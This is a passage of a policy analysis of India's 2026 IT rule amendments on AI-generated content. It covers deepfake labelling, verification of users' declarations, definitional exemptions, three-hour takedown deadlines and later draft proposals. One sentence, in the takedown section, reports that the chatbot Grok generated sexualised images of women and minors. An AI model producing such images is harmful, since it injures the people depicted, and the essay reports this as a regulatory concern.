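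SFLC.in, a digital rights organisation, argued that MeitY could not solve this by changing the rules, and that Parliament would have to amend the IT Act to cover generative AI platforms. The draft rules cited the government's power under section 87 of the Act, which includes making guidelines for intermediaries. That power does not allow a ministry to decide that another kind of company is an intermediary.

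The distinction between AI providers and hosts affects how well verification can work. A company that runs an image generator knows its output is synthetic and can mark each picture as it makes it. A social network that receives the picture may not know where it came from. If the law does not cover the generator, more pictures arrive unmarked, and the social network has to infer whether they are synthetic, which is less reliable. Better rules for AI providers would therefore make verification easier for hosts, but they would not help with pictures from open models that people run on their own computers.

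### Would "reasonable" measures have been enough?

The best reply to IAMAI is that rule 4(1A) required "reasonable and appropriate" measures suited to the kind of upload, not a perfect detector. A platform might have complied by reading provenance records on every file and using classifiers only where they worked well. It could have treated a realistic video differently from a two-line text post, for which there may be no useful test.

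Officials also thought that platforms could verify declarations. An IT ministry official said that large platforms were already using detection tools, according to a news explainer carried by LexisNexis (2026). This is a fair answer to a claim that detection is impossible, but a weaker one to the claim that platforms cannot verify every post, since a company may be able to detect likely fakes without being able to certify that everything else is genuine.

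The government also had a good reason to want some check on declarations, because a fraudster who makes a fake video of a minister will not declare it. Declarations alone would mostly have produced labels on honest users' work. Viewers might then have trusted the fraudster's unlabelled video more because they assumed a synthetic one would carry a label.

Verification would not have stopped the most capable fraudsters, who can strip metadata and test a video against public detectors before uploading it. But many people who post fakes are less careful. Some forget to declare them, some do not understand the question, and some upload a file straight from a popular AI tool with its provenance record intact. Platforms could easily catch many of these cases, so IAMAI's objection fails in its broadest form.

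The objection still holds against the explanation at the end of the rule, which required that no SGI appear "without such declaration or label". No detector can guarantee that. On a lenient reading, any answer from the user would count as a declaration, but then a false answer would meet the requirement and the verification duty would serve little purpose. The rest of the explanation required only "reasonable and proportionate" measures. MeitY could have removed most of the difficulty by making that the whole test and stating that a platform would not lose its safe harbour over an honest mistake.

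DSCI's complaint that the draft did not define reasonable measures also still holds. Policy Circle likewise asked, in *Why AI deepfakes regulation in India will fall short*, how platforms were supposed to do the checks. A flexible standard lets platforms change their tools as generators improve, but it leaves them to find out in court whether they have done enough. DSCI suggested that MeitY work out feasible technical standards with the large platforms. These could have specified which provenance records a platform must read and how many genuine uploads its classifier may wrongly flag.

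The requirement to verify everything before publication, which the February 2026 rules kept (SCC Online, 2026), is harder to defend. DSCI preferred to keep the existing system, in which platforms act on notices, and IGAP suggested adding user disclosures and community fact-checks. Both approaches would avoid delaying millions of genuine posts, but a convincing fake could spread widely before anyone reported it. A platform could instead read provenance records at upload, which takes little time, and save slower checks for posts that begin to spread quickly. Some fakes would still reach their first viewers without a label, but the platform would have far fewer posts to check and could have people review the doubtful ones.

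## What did the final rules change, and what happened next?

MeitY notified the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they came into force ten days later. They dropped the 10% label rule and exempted routine editing, but large social networks still had to verify users' declarations. They also set much shorter deadlines for removing unlawful content, a change the October draft had not mentioned.

### IAMAI's objections and the final text

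This table compares IAMAI's reported objections with the draft and with the final notification, G.S.R. 120(E), from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology.

| Objection | Draft text | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The definition catches routine editing | Any information altered by computer that "reasonably appears to be authentic or true" | Only audio and visual content that shows a person or event as if real; exempts good-faith editing that does not materially change the meaning | Largely accepted |
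| The definition is subjective | The same appearance test | Content "likely to be perceived as indistinguishable" from a real person or event | Narrower, but still subjective |
| Mandatory labels are premature | A label on at least 10% of the picture or in the first 10% of the audio | A "prominently" visible label, or a spoken notice at the start of audio | Figure dropped, labels kept |
| Labelling technology is not reliable, interoperable or private | Content "labelled or embedded" with permanent metadata or an identifier | A label and also permanent metadata, "to the extent technically feasible" | Kept, with an exception |
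| Platforms cannot verify every declaration | Declare, verify and label before publication | The same three steps | Rejected |
| Existing law is enough | Separate duties for SGI | Separate duties for SGI, plus a duty to prevent unlawful SGI | Rejected |

The definition changed most. It no longer covers AI-written articles and posts, and it probably excludes a generated photograph of an empty beach, because the image shows neither a person nor an event. The travel blog's portrait still needs a label even though its subject does not exist, because the rule applies to any figure that viewers would take for a natural person.

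The first exemption covers colour adjustment and noise reduction, so IAMAI's two examples no longer need labels. It does not cover edits that materially change the substance, context or meaning, so a speech in which AI has replaced two words still counts as SGI. The second exemption covers the good-faith preparation of documents, training materials and research, unless the result is a false document. The third covers accessibility, translation and similar improvements.

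MeitY's FAQ, which a website reproduces in condensed form as MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, adds that blurring faces or number plates does not create SGI. ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling* (2026) gives further examples from the FAQ, including adding subtitles and stabilising shaky video. These answers help platforms design their upload forms, but the FAQ is not a legal document, and a court could read the exemptions differently.

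The audio rule is also more practical, because a podcast of any length now needs only a "prominently prefixed" disclosure, which could be one sentence at the beginning. For video, the final text does not specify how long the label must stay on screen.

#### Some synthetic content is now prohibited

The draft mainly required disclosure. The final version of rule 3(3) also requires services to use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users making or sharing unlawful SGI. It lists four kinds:

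- child abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and other sexual, obscene or privacy-invading content;
- false documents and electronic records;
- content about preparing or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition;
- false depictions of a person or real-world event that are likely to deceive.

Services have to label only the SGI that they are not required to try to block. Blocking is a better response to fake intimate images than labelling, but it is less clear what services should do with satire. If a comedian's lifelike video of a minister singing in the bath is likely to deceive people, the service must try to block it. Otherwise, the service must label it. But a prominent label makes the video less likely to deceive, and the rules do not specify whether the service should judge the video with or without the label. If the service must judge it without the label, the final rules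 prohibit some satire that the draft would have allowed with one.

Nishith Desai Associates' *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026) also describes satire as a grey area, because people will disagree about whether a video is indistinguishable from reality. It notes that rule 3(3) now covers services that only enable people to publish, transmit or share SGI. The draft applied to services that helped people make or alter it. Messaging apps and cloud storage companies may therefore have labelling duties they would not have had under the draft. For IAMAI members that host content but offer no AI tools, this part of the final text is worse than the draft.

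#### Metadata and verification

The final rule clearly requires both a label and metadata, whereas the draft's "labelled or embedded" was ambiguous. A company can omit the metadata where including it is not technically feasible, but this exception does not cover the label. The metadata must identify the computer resource that made or altered the content. This eases the concern about tracing users, but a company could still match a file's unique identifier to its own account records.

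MeitY left the declaration and verification duties in rule 4(1A) almost unchanged. In its FAQ, it suggests that platforms ask users "AI-generated: Yes/No" and then check metadata and detection signals. This is close to the layered approach that might have made the draft workable, but MeitY sets no accuracy standard. The rule's explanation keeps its strict wording on unlabelled SGI, so it is still unclear, as it was in the draft, how the rules treat honest mistakes. Nishith Desai Associates expect some platforms to respond by labelling so much content that users stop paying attention to the labels.

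Two other additions affect this risk. Under Rule 3(1)(cb), a service can become aware of a labelling breach through a user's complaint, among other ways, and must then act quickly. Rule 2(1B) protects platforms that remove content to comply with the rules, including when they use automated tools to find it. It does not mention labels, so the draft's gap in protection for mistaken labels remains.

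The final rules also made rule 4(4) stricter. Large social networks must now deploy automated tools against child abuse material and copies of content they have already removed. Previously, they only had to "endeavour" to do so. JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the draft had not changed these provisions.

### Who persuaded MeitY to drop the 10% figure?

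An unnamed senior official said MeitY removed the figure after consulting technology companies, according to MyInd's *Prominent AI labels, faster takedowns* (2026). The companies had complained that such a large label would leave less room for the content and make it less appealing. MyInd does not say who the official was speaking to, and its article is weaker evidence than a published ministry statement would be.

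The explanation is believable, but it is about how posts look. The objection to labels that Aryan quotes from IAMAI's submission is about the technology, not the labels' size.

IAMAI's members include Google and Meta, so the official may well have been describing complaints from companies that IAMAI represents. Those companies could also have lobbied MeitY directly or through other associations. WITNESS, which does not represent technology companies, had also called the 10% overlay impractical. JSA names Nasscom among the industry bodies that complained about feasibility and excessive breadth, and Nishith Desai Associates believes MeitY adopted several suggestions from its submission. With this many objectors, MeitY might have dropped the 10% figure even if IAMAI had filed nothing.

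There is better evidence that IAMAI influenced the definition. The first exemption in the final rules begins with "routine or good-faith editing", which is close to IAMAI's phrase, and mentions the kinds of edit in both of IAMAI's examples. Officials may have taken this wording from IAMAI, although these are common terms and another submission could have used them. The third exemption resembles WITNESS's request to exclude captioning and translation.

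### Three hours to remove content

The public consultation covered labels and verification but not removal deadlines, which first appeared in the final rules.

| Duty | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Act on a person's complaint about nudity, sexual images or impersonation of them | 24 hours | 2 hours |
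| Resolve most other complaints seeking removal of prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Resolve general complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The deadlines apply to ordinary posts as well as AI-generated ones. If a notice arrives at 2 a.m., the platform must remove the post by 5 a.m. A large company probably has moderators working at that hour, but a small forum may not.

Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary at MeitY, defended the change in ThePrint's *3 hrs to take down content* (2026). He argued that when a platform removes abusive content after 36 hours, "the damage is done". He cited Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which had produced sexualised images of women and minors. He thought platforms could remove such content instantly, because they already use automated systems to take down copyrighted cricket clips.

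The cricket comparison is only partly convincing. A copyright system can compare an upload with a reference copy from the rights holder, but a platform can't use a reference copy to determine whether a new political video is unlawful. However, a government notice identifies the content, so a platform acting on one doesn't have to search for it. One industry expert told ThePrint that the deadline was "doable" because platforms already meet similar ones during elections.

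Companies have difficulty deciding whether a notice is justified. Rahil Chatterjee, a lawyer at Ikigai Law quoted by MyInd, said that there is often no immediate test of illegality and that official notices do not always make the reason clear. The Broadband India Forum (BIF), an industry group whose patrons include Meta and Google, said that companies need several internal checks and approvals before they can act. Prateek Waghre of the Tech Global Institute, a non-profit organisation, expected platforms to comply with doubtful notices because refusing could have such serious consequences.

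Waghre's prediction seems right, because a platform loses very little by removing a lawful post but may lose safe harbour by keeping an unlawful one. The two-hour deadline for intimate images is easier to defend, since staff can often recognise such an image without a long legal review and the harm grows as people copy it. For contested political speech, some in the industry favour a "stop-the-clock" system, in which a platform restricts a post while it reviews the notice. That would limit the spread of a harmful fake and give the platform time to restore a lawful post.

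MeitY also gave companies only ten days to comply with the new rules. In that time, the largest social networks had to add a declaration to their upload forms, connect it to a verification system and display the resulting labels. Industry representatives complained this was too little time to "rewire infrastructure". Six days after the rules took effect, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected references to criminal statutes but left the labels and deadlines unchanged.

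An insider at another industry body told ThePrint that "nobody is happy with the rules", partly because MeitY had not consulted anyone on the three-hour deadline. IAMAI, Nasscom and BIF were preparing submissions to the ministry. Officials from these bodies said their main concerns were the deadline and the short time before the rules took effect, but it is unclear what IAMAI finally told MeitY. CCIA (2026), an American technology trade group, continued the argument about detection, warning that a service may be unable to tell whether content is artificial, and so may be unable to monitor for it or assess a complaint about it.

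The Grok case gives some support to IAMAI's claim that existing law was enough to deal with unlawful content. In January 2026, before the new rules, the government sent X a formal notice and warned that it could lose safe harbour. X responded by blocking about 3,500 pieces of content and deleting more than 600 accounts. Singh would reply that X acted too late for the people in the images.

### The second round of proposals

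MeitY published a draft Second Amendment on 30 March 2026, with comments due by 14 April, and later extended the deadline to 29 April. On 21 April it added a proposal on labels and moved the deadline to 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology extended consultation* (2026).

The added proposal would require a "continuous and clearly visible display of label" "throughout the duration of the content in visual display", as quoted in Chambers and Partners' *India tightens oversight on AI-generated content under IT Rules*. Rediff's *AI-Generated Content* says the proposal covers photos, audio, text and video, but the quoted wording covers only visual displays, and text alone no longer counts as synthetically generated information (SGI).

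A continuous label would close a gap in the February rules, under which a company might argue that a large notice in the first two seconds of a video was prominent enough. Someone who joined a livestream late would miss that notice, and anyone who cut a clip from the middle would leave it out. A continuous label would still appear in the clip, though people could crop it out if it were near the edge. The proposal sets no minimum size, so a small icon might satisfy it. Companies that disliked losing a tenth of the frame may find this easier to accept, but it is unclear whether IAMAI supported the proposal or even commented on it.

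Another part of the draft, rule 3(4), could affect labels more in the long run. Platforms would have to follow MeitY's written advisories, clarifications and guidelines as part of the due diligence required for safe harbour. The ministry would have to state the legal basis of each document and keep it consistent with the Act and the rules. An advisory explaining the word "prominently" might meet those conditions, so MeitY could perhaps bring back a minimum label size without amending the rules again.

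SFLC.in's *Comments on the Draft IT Second Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) objects that advisories and guidelines are not "law" under the constitutional clause that allows restrictions on speech. It relies on the Supreme Court's judgment in *Bijoe Emmanuel v. State of Kerala*. MeitY could reply that the binding force would come from rule 3(4), itself a statutory rule. That would only partly answer the objection, because the ministry could still write new restrictions later in documents that nobody had debated. A submission from the Delhi university JNU (2026) asked MeitY to withdraw the whole draft and called the original 15 days inadequate.

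MeitY had apparently not adopted rule 3(4) by late August. An official told Hindustan Times at the time that the ministry might notify the rule separately from the rest of the draft (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026). It is unclear whether MeitY has since adopted the rule, or whether it has adopted the continuous label.

Some news reports that month confused these proposals with the rules already in force. The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) presented the February deadline as a new plan, and Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, wrote that the deadline would apply only if the changes took effect. But Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, had told the Lok Sabha on 6 August that intermediaries "are now required" to meet it, according to ProKerala's *Govt strengthens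 framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). The gazette confirms that the rules had been in force since 20 February.

The government has been less clear about which AI companies the rules bind. In July it told Parliament that a generative AI service's status as an intermediary "depends upon the nature of the service provided", as ANI reported in *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). It added that intermediaries that broke the rules would lose their safe harbour under section 79. So a company that only runs an image generator still cannot be sure that it qualifies for safe harbour in the first place.

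By November the government was considering changes to safe harbour. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) reported that the changes could make platforms liable for content that their algorithms promote and let users seek faster removal of deepfakes and non-consensual images. This liability could matter more to large social networks than the size of a label, since their algorithms choose much of what users see.

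When platforms remove posts quickly, users may not know why. MeitY has also responded to this problem. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reports that a December advisory asks platforms to share government takedown notices, including the alleged violation, with the users concerned. This should help users challenge mistakes, though only after the platform has removed the post. The advisory does not cover orders under section 69A of the IT Act, a separate power that lets the government block content on specified grounds. If MeitY adopted rule 3(4), platforms could have to follow such advisories to keep their safe harbour.
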